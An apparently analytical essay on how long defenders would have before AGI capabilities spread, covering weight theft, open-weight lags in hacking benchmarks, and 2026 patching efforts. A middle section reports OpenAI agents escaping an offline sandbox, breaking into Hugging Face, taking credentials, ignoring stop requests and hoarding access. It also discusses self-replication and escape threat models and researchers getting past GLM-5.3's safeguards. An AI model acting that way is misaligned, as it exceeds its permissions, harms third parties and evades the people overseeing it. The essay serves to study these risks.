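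A developer can also limit what others learn from its model by making it refuse some requests. British and American government institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which measures the ability to write attacks on browser software. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 with their outer safeguards switched off. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable. The Decoder suggests that distillation might explain the gap, because Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests and Moonshot could not have copied answers Claude never gave.

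If this explanation is right, refusals kept a dangerous skill from a follower, but perhaps not for long. In August, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent on the same test. If its figures are comparable with the institutes', Z.ai closed more than half the gap between GLM-5.2 and the American models, presumably without many examples of hacking from Claude.

### Theft and RAND's security levels

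According to RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a thief who has copied a model's weights needs only the architecture and chips to run the model. The architecture is the arrangement of calculations that use the weights, and the thief might be able to infer it from the weights.

A thief who steals a model's weights gets one finished model and only some of the methods behind it. A state that wants to compete for years might prefer to steal the methods, which it can apply to every later model if it has the chips, data and engineers. The finished model is more valuable to a group that wants to use an AGI to cause harm.

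By the time RAND wrote its report, at least one and arguably two of the most capable models of their time had leaked irreversibly. RAND cites the leaks of a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Two leaks are too few to show how quickly a thief would get an AGI. Far less was also at stake then, so both attackers and guards would probably try harder now.

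RAND grades a developer's security by the strongest attacker it could probably stop, on a scale from SL1 to SL5. *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, explains the scale in simple terms. A developer at SL1 can stop amateurs, and one at SL3 can stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. SL3 is close to the standard that Hendrycks and colleagues propose. SL5 is meant to protect a developer that a state has made its top target.

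The first AGI would probably need SL5, since the intelligence services of every major power would want to steal it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft of requirements for that level, describes attackers whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge. It aims for security that "could plausibly thwart" them, which is a modest claim for the highest level.

Laboratories don't say publicly which level they have reached, according to the FAR.AI talk. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents gained administrator access to a research cluster without permission, which suggests that its research systems were well short of the top of the scale. OpenAI has since announced tighter control over access to its weights.

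The weights do have one protection that the methods lack, which is their size. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes. If a developer limited all outgoing traffic from the machines that hold them to one megabit per second, copying them over the network would take

$$\frac{1.56 \times 10^{12} \times 8}{10^{6}} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{7} \text{ seconds} \approx 144 \text{ days}.$$

That would give guards plenty of time to notice. The limit is unrealistic for machines that serve millions of customers, and it would not stop an employee from carrying out a disk. But it shows why RAND considers weights easier to protect than ideas.

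### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

Open release gives people the weights they would otherwise have to steal, without the risk of getting caught. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 as an online service on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights. It published them on 28 August, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). Z.ai said it had used the two weeks for extra safety evaluation.

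Running the model takes much less hardware than running Kimi K3. According to IlSoftware.it, the model has about 744 billion weights, and the official version uses one byte for each. The weights therefore take up about 744 gigabytes, which fits in the 1,128 gigabytes of memory on a single server with eight H200 chips.

Z.ai also attached a condition to the weights, but it will stop very few people. Under the licence, an organisation must pass a safety review only if it has more than 10 billion dollars in annual revenue and wants to offer GLM-5.3 as a service. This covers the largest cloud companies. Everyone else can download the model, modify it and use it commercially, and a criminal would ignore the licence. The condition is Z.ai's own, not a government rule.

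A two-week delay adds little to the window by itself. The leading companies keep their best models closed, so an AGI's weights would more likely come from a follower that catches up and then publishes them. The public would get them after the follower's lag plus any delay it adds before release. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put open models 6 to 7 months behind closed ones in hacking ability in October, and two more weeks would lengthen that gap by less than a tenth.

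The pause could still be useful if Z.ai were willing to cancel the release. Testers who found that a model could help someone make a pandemic virus would have two weeks to raise the alarm before the weights were public. But if the publication date is fixed before the tests begin, the tests can only lead to small repairs. Even those repairs failed for GLM-5.3, since Anthropic's researchers got past its safeguards with simple techniques.

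Developers also switch between open and closed release. Epoch AI notes that Meta moved towards closed models after Mark Zuckerberg called open source "the path forward" in 2024, and that the Chinese company Baidu dropped its commitment to closed models after the success of R1. A forecast of the window that assumes developers will keep publishing as they do today could be out of date within a year.

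### The break-in at Hugging Face

A model can escape from the leading developer without any other developer being involved. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. An internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release caused most of the trouble. Agents running on this model were supposed to work offline and without contact with each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they found ways onto the internet, shared what they learned and broke into Hugging Face. They ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging system.

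Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. An alert at OpenAI on 19 July started an investigation, and the next day the company connected the alert to the break-in. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

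Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier warnings that OpenAI missed or did not act on. An agent first got unauthorised internet access on 26 May, during training, and a team inside the company noticed such access within days. But the people who dealt with a related outage in early July did not understand how serious it was.

OpenAI stopped the tests, isolated the model's weights and delayed its largest training runs. It now monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

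OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. This estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors using the behaviour they had missed. OpenAI also found that the instructions and controls around its public products can make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack the infrastructure it runs on. Because many agents run at once, some attacks could still happen. If 5 percent of runs led to an attack without these controls and 0.05 percent with them, 10,000 runs would include about five attacks.

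Outsiders have checked only part of what happened. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI asked them to examine only the events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period leaves out the warnings in May and most of the week in which the agents broke further into OpenAI's own network.

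### How an escape could leave no window

If an AGI with hostile aims escapes on the day it first exists, $T_{\text{escape}}$ equals $T_{\text{AGI}}$ and the window is zero, however well the developer guards the weights against thieves and however far behind the followers are. The public could even learn of the escape late. In the OpenAI case, 54 days passed between the first unauthorised internet access and the alert that started the investigation, and 56 days passed before the public learned who was responsible. A hostile AGI with the same head start would have almost two months to act before most defenders knew about it.

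To escape lastingly, an AI would have to move its weights to other chips and keep them running there. The agents at Hugging Face ran commands on other companies' machines, but OpenAI's account does not describe any copy of the model running on those machines. OpenAI could therefore stop the agents by ending the tests.

The UK AI Security Institute tested these abilities in *RepliBench* (2025). It divided self-replication into getting money and computing power, copying weights out of a laboratory, starting a copy on new hardware, and keeping that copy running. Five models attempted 86 tasks in 20 groups. The best of them, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the groups, and in 9 groups on the hardest versions of the tasks. Models could rent cloud servers and copy weights with simple protection. They had trouble passing identity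 checks and setting up copies that would last. The Institute concluded that none of the models was yet a credible threat.

That conclusion is now old, because the models tested date from early 2025 or before. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were clearly much better at getting into other people's systems, but they did not try to copy themselves, so their success is weak evidence about whether newer models could keep a copy running. If identity checks remain the obstacle, the companies that rent out chips are an important part of the defence.

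### Why these agents were not a malicious AGI

The agents were trying to pass a test, and looked at Hugging Face for answers to hacking problems that none of OpenAI's models had solved. Most already had the answer that the test required, but wrongly expected the grader to check how they had found it as well. Their activity at Hugging Face did not improve their scores. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's report told Fortune that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things".

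They were also far from a coordinated attempt to seize power. Agents got in each other's way and ignored requests to stop. Some refused to take part because they considered the break-in unethical, and a few interfered with the transfer of private data. There is also no agreement that any current model is an AGI.

The innocent motive is only partly reassuring. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised but continued anyway. One hesitated, then went ahead when another agent told it to. Others stopped working on their own task to collect access and credentials that the group might use later. An AI that wanted to take over would do the same, since access is useful for almost any goal. A more capable system could do a lot of harm this way without wanting to hurt anyone.

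Tests other than OpenAI's have also caused such trouble. In November Epoch AI reported that agents had probed its website and impersonated staff during an outside evaluation in October involving a company called Trajectory Labs. The agents got no private data.

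## How far behind the frontier followers are

If an AGI neither leaks nor escapes, the window lasts until a follower builds one. For now, the best guide to how long that might take is followers' current lag behind the frontier. Most studies compare closed models with open-weight ones, because a small group could most easily get a capable model by downloading it. Estimates of how far the best open models trail the frontier range from about three to ten months.

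### Starting and stopping the clock

*How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis by the team behind the WeirdML benchmark, divides each benchmark into score thresholds, usually 5 percentage points apart. It then measures the time between the first closed model and the first open model crossing each threshold. At several thresholds, OpenAI's o1-preview was the first closed model to cross and DeepSeek's R1 was the first open one, 4.3 months later.

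One open model can reach several score thresholds at once, ending the open models' lag at each. A reader asked about DeepSeek V4-Pro, which came out in April 2026 and scored 46 percent in a US government run of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles. The team agreed that an official score at about that level would end some lags of five months and others of eight or nine. All of them would count, since open models had been behind at those thresholds for that long.

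Missing results are the main difficulty in measuring the lag. If nobody tested the model that would have crossed a threshold first, the measured lag starts or ends too late. The team had Claude Opus 4.7 judge which crossings were plausible, and overruled it in some cases. Luck also affects the measurement, because the first model to cross a threshold has often had an unusually good run. Most benchmarks include more closed models than open ones, so closed models have more chances of a lucky result, which makes the lag look longer.

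This method looks backward. It tells us how old the closed models are that today's best open model can match. The defence window depends on when an open model will match today's best closed one, and that clock is still running. If open models are $G$ points behind, the two lags are roughly

$$L_{\text{back}} = \frac{G}{v_{\text{leader}}}, \qquad L_{\text{forward}} = \frac{G}{v_{\text{follower}}},$$

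where $v_{\text{leader}}$ is how fast the leader gained those points and $v_{\text{follower}}$ is how fast the follower will gain them. Suppose the gap is 8 points, the leader has been gaining 16 points a year and the follower will gain 12. The backward lag is six months, but the follower needs eight months to reach the leader's current level.

A sudden leap makes the difference much larger. If the leader releases a model tomorrow that is another 8 points better, the backward lag is still six months, because the open model still matches the same older closed model. But the follower now needs 16 months to match the leader. If the first AGI is such a leap, lags measured beforehand will underestimate the window, unless followers also speed up.

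### General ability

In October 2025 Epoch AI found that open models had trailed the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90 percent interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag varied a lot. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, but Meta's open Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model for about seven weeks in 2024, until OpenAI released o1-mini.

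Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged the closed frontier by an average of four months from January to May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date when the closed frontier was not significantly better. This method favours open models, because it counts an open model as equal if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of resampled results. If the open model must have the higher score, the average lag grows to six months.

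How far Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 is behind the frontier depends on the rule used. When it came out on 20 April 2026, it scored 151.6, above GPT-5 from the previous August (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 18 November (153.5). By score alone, it was at least five months behind on release and more than six months behind by 28 May, since the lag grows every day until the next open release. But the margin of error on its score runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so the generous rule can treat it as equal to newer models.

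The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap is growing. Four months lies within the earlier interval, and Epoch also switched from averaging across levels of ability to averaging across days.

The WeirdML team found longer lags using 17 benchmarks and about 110 data points. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones, whose questions the organisers don't publish.

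The most likely reason is training to the test. Developers of open models may leave benchmark questions in the training data, or keep adjusting a model until its public scores rise. Interconnects also presumes that leading Chinese laboratories focus slightly more on benchmarks than American ones do, in order to appear just behind the frontier. It adds that explaining their success entirely this way would be "incredibly naive and incorrect", since the models are strong.

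Some of the difference may come from the testing itself. To keep private questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes work slightly worse than the developer's own. OpenAI also had access to part of FrontierMath, a private set of hard mathematics problems, and the private ARC puzzles have passed through closed developers' services. Either exposure could help closed models reach a threshold early and so exaggerate the lag.

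The private figure still seems the better guide to misuse, because an attacker needs a model that works on a network it wasn't trained for. The WeirdML team speculates that the lag on real tasks is even longer, because large closed developers have more business customers and so get more feedback from actual use.

### The closest followers are other closed developers

A comparison of open and closed models leaves out the followers nearest to the frontier. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex both appeared on 5 February 2026, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro followed two weeks later. Epoch AI scores them at 155.3, 155.9 and 156.6, which are too close to rank with confidence. Meta's closed Muse Spark scored 155.1 in April, two months after the other three.

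If one of these companies built an AGI, another might therefore have its own within weeks or a few months. The window could stay open if the second company acted responsibly, but it is hard to believe it would last for years unless a government restrained all the companies.

China's closed models do not seem to be ahead of its open ones. A preview version of Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150.2, slightly less than the open Kimi K2.6, released the same day. The WeirdML team also gets almost the same lags since July 2024 when it counts only Chinese open models. So the lag of open models is now mostly the lag of Chinese developers behind American ones. If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, small groups might have to wait much longer for an AGI, but the Chinese government would not.

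### Lags in hacking ability

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has made the most carefully designed comparison of hacking skills. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, put the lag at 4 to 7 months. AISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro in two ways.

The shorter lag comes from 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. They range from tasks for a technically minded novice to eight that usually require an expert with over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, from June, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched a model from five months earlier.

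The longer lag comes from simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. One network, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled about where Opus 4.5 had. Opus 4.5 is almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is also seven months older and was not a leading model in hacking even when it was new.

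AISI considers the networks weaker evidence because there are only a few of them. It is also unclear whether a model stalls because it can't get past a particular defence or because it loses track of a long plan. The networks have no defenders who respond to an attack, so a model that completes a network might still fail against a well-guarded company.

Other studies give similar lags. The research firm Lyptus found in April that open models trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months on 291 hacking tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus measures ability by how long a task would take a human expert, and found that the length of task the best models can do has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Because the lag equals the doubling time, open models can handle tasks about half as long as closed ones can.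 In October Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the frontier.

Kimi K3 also fell well short of the frontier when AISI and its American counterpart tested it in July. The Decoder reports that it reached step 17 on average on The Last Ones, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 gained full control through none of the 41 browser flaws, while the leading American models did so through 20.

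A test in November produced a much smaller gap. The evaluation company Vals had models break into two simulated company networks and use one of them to get into a second company. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which summarises a report in Wired, says that OpenAI's restricted GPT-6 Sol Daybreak met about 81 percent of the goals and an open DeepSeek model 73 percent. On the harder network, OpenAI's model met 27 of 31 goals and DeepSeek's met 21. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* describes the overall figures as averages of the two tests. If both tests count equally, that would mean DeepSeek's model did slightly better on the easier network, meeting about 78 percent of the goals to OpenAI's 75 percent.

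The two models were level on the easier attack, but OpenAI's was clearly ahead on the longer one, much as in AISI's tests. We can't convert this result into a lag in months without knowing which older closed model scores 73 percent. OpenAI also introduced the stronger GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, so the gap to its best restricted model may be wider.

A second November test seems to put open models ahead. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that the Israeli firm A Security planted 14 flaws in each of several web applications and had seven models look for them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 percent in every run, while GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash each found 86 percent per run, a difference of one flaw in 14. All three were close to the maximum, so the test can't show how far apart they would be on harder work. It included models from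 Google, xAI and OpenAI but none from Anthropic.

### Whether the gap is narrowing or widening

AISI says the gap is narrowing. In its internal tests, open models released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind in hacking, compared with 4 to 7 months for the two it tested in 2026. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* from December 2025, using outside data, also found that the gap had narrowed over the previous two years, to between 4 and 8 months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives the shortest recent lag. In June, GLM-5.2 matched the score of a closed model from 3.4 months earlier on an index compiled by the company Artificial Analysis.

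The WeirdML team thinks the gap between open and closed models is widening. It finds that the gap was smallest when R1 came out in January 2025 and has grown since, on both public and private benchmarks. The two groups share no benchmarks, so it is less likely that one flawed test produced the trend. An earlier post, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing*, notes that open models had not caught up with o1 on one kind of task after 11 months, although R1 had matched o1-preview on other tests within five months.

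Both claims can be true, because they concern different abilities and different starting dates. AISI measured hacking, which depends largely on understanding and writing code. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* finds that open models went from 15 months behind in coding to a month or two, while their lag on most other tests grew moderately. The average lag across tests stayed just under five months. The paper's title reflects a more dramatic reading of the same data, in which the gap would close by that date. The WeirdML team measured the growth in the lag from R1, when the lag was at its lowest, so some growth was likely afterwards.

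A lag can also shrink in months while the gap in ability grows. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) gives two AISI estimates of how fast the length of hacking tasks that models can do reliably has been doubling. In November 2025 the estimate was every 8 months, and in February 2026 it was every 4.7. With an 8-month doubling time, a leader 8 months ahead can do tasks twice as long as the follower can. With a 4.7-month doubling time, a leader only 5.5 months ahead can do tasks

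$$2^{5.5/4.7} \approx 2.25$$

times as long. Defenders who need time to install repairs are worse off in the second case. Defenders who rely on having a better model than the attacker are slightly better off.

None of the trends is strong enough to extrapolate very far. AISI's recent range comes from two open models, and one good release can change it by months. I would put more weight on the size of the gap than on whether it is growing or shrinking, because the gap has stayed between about three and ten months in most of these studies.

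### Unreleased models and untapped ability

Developers do not release everything they build, so measurements of the lag often start late. Epoch AI can only score models with enough public test results, and it warns that leading companies sometimes hold back their most capable models. If a company has a model for three months before outsiders can test it, and an open model matches it four months after that, the true lag is seven months, but outsiders can use only the last four to prepare.

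Weak elicitation makes the lag look too long. Elicitation means getting a model to do as well as it can, for instance by giving it better tools or more time to think. AISI made no special effort of this kind with the open models and says it probably underestimated them slightly. In SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*, Drew Dennison of the security company Semgrep says that the biggest differences in his company's tests came from adding software that directed the model to the parts of the code worth attacking, rather than from changing the model.

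The amount of text a model may produce can matter even more. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3 Codex could do hacking tasks that take an expert 3.1 hours when it had a budget of two million tokens, and 10.5 hours when it had ten million. At one doubling every 5.7 months, that improvement is worth

$$5.7 \times \log_2\left(\frac{10.5}{3.1}\right) \approx 10 \text{ months}$$

of progress, more than most estimates of the lag. If open models gain as much from a bigger budget, an attacker who spends freely on an open model could do better than a defender who uses a newer closed one sparingly.

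Open models also make repeated attempts cheaper. In AISI's tests, a full attempt at a network cost about 85 dollars with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated 46 dollars with GLM-5.2 and 1.19 dollars with DeepSeek V4-Pro. In the Vals test, an attempt cost 17 to 46 dollars with OpenAI's model and 2 to 3 dollars with DeepSeek's. If each try is independent and has a 10 percent chance of success, an attacker has a 61 percent chance of succeeding at least once in nine tries. On a real network, though, early failures might alert the defenders.

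A benchmark score from an open model's first week also misses any improvements that users make to it later.

### Claude Mythos Preview as a trial

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and expected many companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months, between October 2026 and April 2027. In June, Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, said that open models might be only five to seven months behind the frontier (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). At that lag, an open model would match Mythos Preview between September and November 2026.

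Closed rivals came close to Mythos Preview almost immediately. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also from April, completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, compared with 6 of 10 for Mythos Preview. By July, GPT-5.6 had overtaken Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, according to SC Media.

Open models have matched Mythos Preview on some tests but not others. The table compares it with the best open result on three tests.

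| Test | Mythos Preview | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| Working attacks on a browser component, 410 attempts | 56 | 50 (GLM-5.3, August) |
| ExploitBench score | 57.2 | 54.4 (GLM-5.3, August, reported by Z.ai) |
| The Last Ones, complete attacks in 10 runs | 6 | 1 (Kimi K3, July) |

The difference between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview on the browser attacks, which researchers at Anthropic ran, is small enough to be chance. GLM-5.3 had therefore roughly matched Mythos Preview at this task between four and five months after Mythos Preview was announced. That was sooner than most people expected. In July, Dennison said that "nothing open-weight is close" at writing working attacks.

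The second row adds less support than it seems to. Z.ai tested its own model, and the score for Mythos Preview comes from a social media post that Mediafax reproduces, so the test conditions may differ. The two rows also may not be independent, since the 410 attempts could be ten tries at each of ExploitBench's 41 flaws.

Mythos Preview also stood out at writing attacks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can write an attack, and found a major advance there. More models have always been able to find flaws than to write attacks. On Semgrep's test for one common type of website flaw, GLM-5.2 scored slightly higher than the best Claude model Semgrep tried, 39 percent against 37, though Semgrep did not test Mythos Preview.

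Kimi K3 was, however, almost certainly worse than Mythos Preview at carrying out a complete attack on a network. A model with Mythos Preview's 60 percent success rate on The Last Ones would finish that simulation at most once in ten runs only about 0.2 percent of the time. Kimi K3 could have been as good as GPT-5.5, since a model with GPT-5.5's 30 percent success rate would do that badly about 15 percent of the time. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete another simulation, an attack on an industrial control system, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

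GLM-5.3 and the DeepSeek model in the Vals test are both newer than Kimi K3, and either might do better on The Last Ones. DeepSeek's 73 percent in the Vals test suggests that open models have improved at complete attacks since July. But Vals used different networks, so its result doesn't establish whether an open model has caught up with Mythos Preview.

Epoch's October estimate suggests otherwise. A lag of six to seven months would put GLM-5.3, released in August, level with the best models of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. So as of December 2026, there is good evidence that an open model has matched Mythos Preview at writing browser attacks, but not that one has matched it at hacking as a whole.

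## How long defence takes: evidence from software security in 2026

From April 2026 until Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 at the end of August, selected defenders had access to Claude Mythos Preview, which was better at writing browser attacks than any downloadable model. That period and the following autumn are the closest thing so far to a trial of a defence window, though only a partial one because it mostly concerns software.

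### What defenders did with early access

Anthropic shared Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing instead of releasing it to everyone. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's skill at building complete attacks as one of the main reasons. The partners included Apple, the security firm CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, according to Ee and Kraprayoon. Starting with partners like these is sensible when time is short, because one fix to the iPhone's software or to Linux can protect a very large number of people.

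Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, also used the model. In 2025 Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security flaws in a typical month. Early in 2026 Anthropic used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, to find 22 Firefox flaws in two weeks, and Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports 60 to 70 fixes a month in February and March and 423 in April, about 17 times the 2025 rate.

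Mythos Preview found 271 of the 423 flaws that Mozilla fixed that month, and Mozilla fixed all 271 in a single release, Firefox 150. Outsiders reported another 41. Mozilla found the remaining 111 itself, about a third with Mythos Preview, a third with other models and a third with older methods. AI therefore found at least four fifths of the 423. Some of the flaws had been in the browser for 15 or 20 years.

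Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, which means that ordinary browsing could trigger them. But an attacker usually has to combine several flaws to get past all of Firefox's defences and take over a computer. Mozilla doesn't check whether each flaw is usable in practice, because it prefers to spend the time finding and fixing more.

The figures also don't show what share of Firefox's flaws is gone, because they count only the flaws Mozilla has fixed, and Mozilla says it has not found them all. If the monthly count fell while Mozilla kept searching with better models, that would suggest the flaws were running out. Neither Mozilla nor Ee and Kraprayoon give the share of discovered flaws that Glasswing's partners as a whole have fixed.

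### Which steps AI has sped up

Defenders have to find a flaw, write a fix, release it and get users to install it. AI has sped up finding flaws the most. Researchers are on course to find about twice as many software flaws in 2026 as in 2025, the previous record year, according to The Korea Times' *Websites go dark worldwide as AI exposes critical security flaws* (2026).

Models help with the second step too. *Daybreak* (2026) says that OpenAI's models have written repairs for major browsers and operating systems. But people still have to check that a repair works and breaks nothing else. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort, or roughly one for every four flaws fixed in April. Few projects have that many people to spare, and AI also gives them more reports to sort through. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) acknowledges that "discovery alone does not protect users" and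 announces a programme to help the volunteers and small teams who maintain free software.

Some companies now ship updates faster because they changed their schedules. Mozilla moved its small updates from monthly to roughly weekly. Others can follow only so far, because a hasty update can do as much damage as an attack. In 2024 a faulty CrowdStrike update disrupted airports around the world.

The time taken by the last step, installing the repair, varies most. Firefox downloads updates by itself and needs only a restart. Microsoft's Windows Autopatch, a service for companies, typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90 percent of a company's computers, and forces a restart on day 11. Many other business systems take weeks or months. A software developer argues in a post at jyn.dev that installing repairs is now the hard part, because some critical systems need a visit from an engineer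 or an update staged carefully to avoid an interruption. A repair also protects only systems that run the repaired software, so a new version of Linux doesn't help a power grid that runs on Windows Server 2012.

### Attacks built from published repairs

Installing fixes slowly has always been risky, because attackers can learn about a flaw from its fix, but this used to take them time. The security firm Mandiant studied 25 such flaws in 2020 and found that attackers had needed a month or more to exploit 16 of them. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft published a fix.

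Models have cut the delay between a published repair and a working attack to hours. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave several of Anthropic's models 18 published repairs to Firefox. Mythos Preview produced working attacks from eight of them without human help. The first took just under an hour, and all eight took about 12 hours. Claude Opus 4.8 produced two. With 21 repairs to Windows, where the models could not see the original code, Mythos Preview produced eight working attacks at an average cost of about 2,000 dollars, and no other model produced any.

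These 16 results may overstate the practical danger. The Firefox test used only the part of the browser that runs scripts, without the browser's other defences. The Windows attacks work only for someone who already has limited access to the computer. A criminal would also have to choose targets, reach them and avoid detection. Xiao and colleagues work for Anthropic, which benefits if people believe that models like its own need careful handling.

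Epoch AI's results are harder to dismiss because they come from outside Anthropic and from GLM-5.3, a model that anyone can download. On 29 October it reported that GLM-5.3 had used Firefox repairs to build working attacks for six releases before the repairs reached users. Each attack cost about 1,000 dollars and needed only one click from the victim.

Such attacks are possible because Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so anyone can see a repair before the release that contains it. For the repairs that Xiao and colleagues studied, the median gap was 19 days. The time for which a user is exposed is roughly

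$$E = t_{\text{ship}} + t_{\text{install}} - t_{\text{attack}},$$

where all three times run in days and the attacker starts when the repair becomes public. With a 19-day gap and a user who updates within a day, an attacker who needs 30 days arrives 10 days too late. An attacker who needs half a day has 19.5 days to strike. If Mozilla ships every repair within a week, the exposure falls to at most 7.5 days. It could fall further if Mozilla kept repairs private until release, though volunteers would then find it harder to check them.

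### The PHP emergency

PHP is the programming language behind about 70 percent of the world's websites. In 2024 a developer working for the PHP Foundation, the small nonprofit that funds work on the language, noticed the first signs of a serious flaw. In *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the Foundation admits that the repair then stalled repeatedly for months, a delay it calls "a structural failure". Nobody had found a practical attack, every possible repair had drawbacks, and the security team, which made decisions by consensus, could not agree on one.

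Early access to a strong model did not end the delay. The Foundation had scanned PHP with Claude Mythos earlier in 2026, but it says the full danger became clear only from reports that began on 11 August. That day the security firm Calif, which had started an audit with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol twelve days earlier, reported that an outsider could use the flaw to run commands on a server without a password. OpenAI reported the same underlying problem that day, and the Google-owned security firm Wiz sent its own report on 24 August. The Foundation made the repair its top priority and released it on 21 October, 71 days after Calif's report.

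The plan was to keep the flaws secret until 22 October. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) summarises the Foundation's account of how the plan failed. On 20 October the reference numbers of two related flaws spread online, and the Foundation brought the release forward by a day. That evening Calif accidentally published a video of a working attack. The next morning the software supplier Chainguard released a repaired version more than six hours before the agreed time, which let attackers study the repair while most users still didn't have it.

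Nobody seems to have meant any harm. A consultant who had posted the reference numbers apologised and said a contact had told them there was no embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*. Chainguard's chief executive defended his decision, saying he had consulted other researchers and released the repair to everyone, not just his customers.

At least one person outside the group may already have known about the flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* reports that someone tried to exploit them on 17 October against a decoy server that Amazon runs to observe attackers. Amazon doesn't know how the attacker learned of them. Cloudflare, which protects many websites, saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the release, hundreds of thousands within two hours after it, and then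 millions.

Governments gave unusually blunt advice. The US National Security Agency told organisations to install the patch immediately or disconnect the affected systems. The FBI gave similar advice, and Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told website administrators to check whether they used PHP. French, Dutch and Belgian authorities took sites offline as a precaution. Australia's cyber agency did the same, which also took down the page containing its advice.

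### Whether the window worked

The damage so far looks small, though more break-ins may still come to light. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reports that three weeks after the release there had been millions of attempts but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, mainly through firewalls whose owners had left the administration page open to the internet. Some experts now think the warnings were overblown. ConsumerAffairs' *PHP security update* notes that the security company Sophos withdrew its report of a successful attack on a customer.

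This is partly a success for early discovery. OpenAI said that as far as it knew, AI had found the flaws before attackers did (quoted in Adam and Volz, 2026, *What is PHP?*). The Foundation had two months to write a difficult repair, and it finished before the mass attacks began. Website owners could also protect themselves within minutes by going offline, which gave them time to install the repair.

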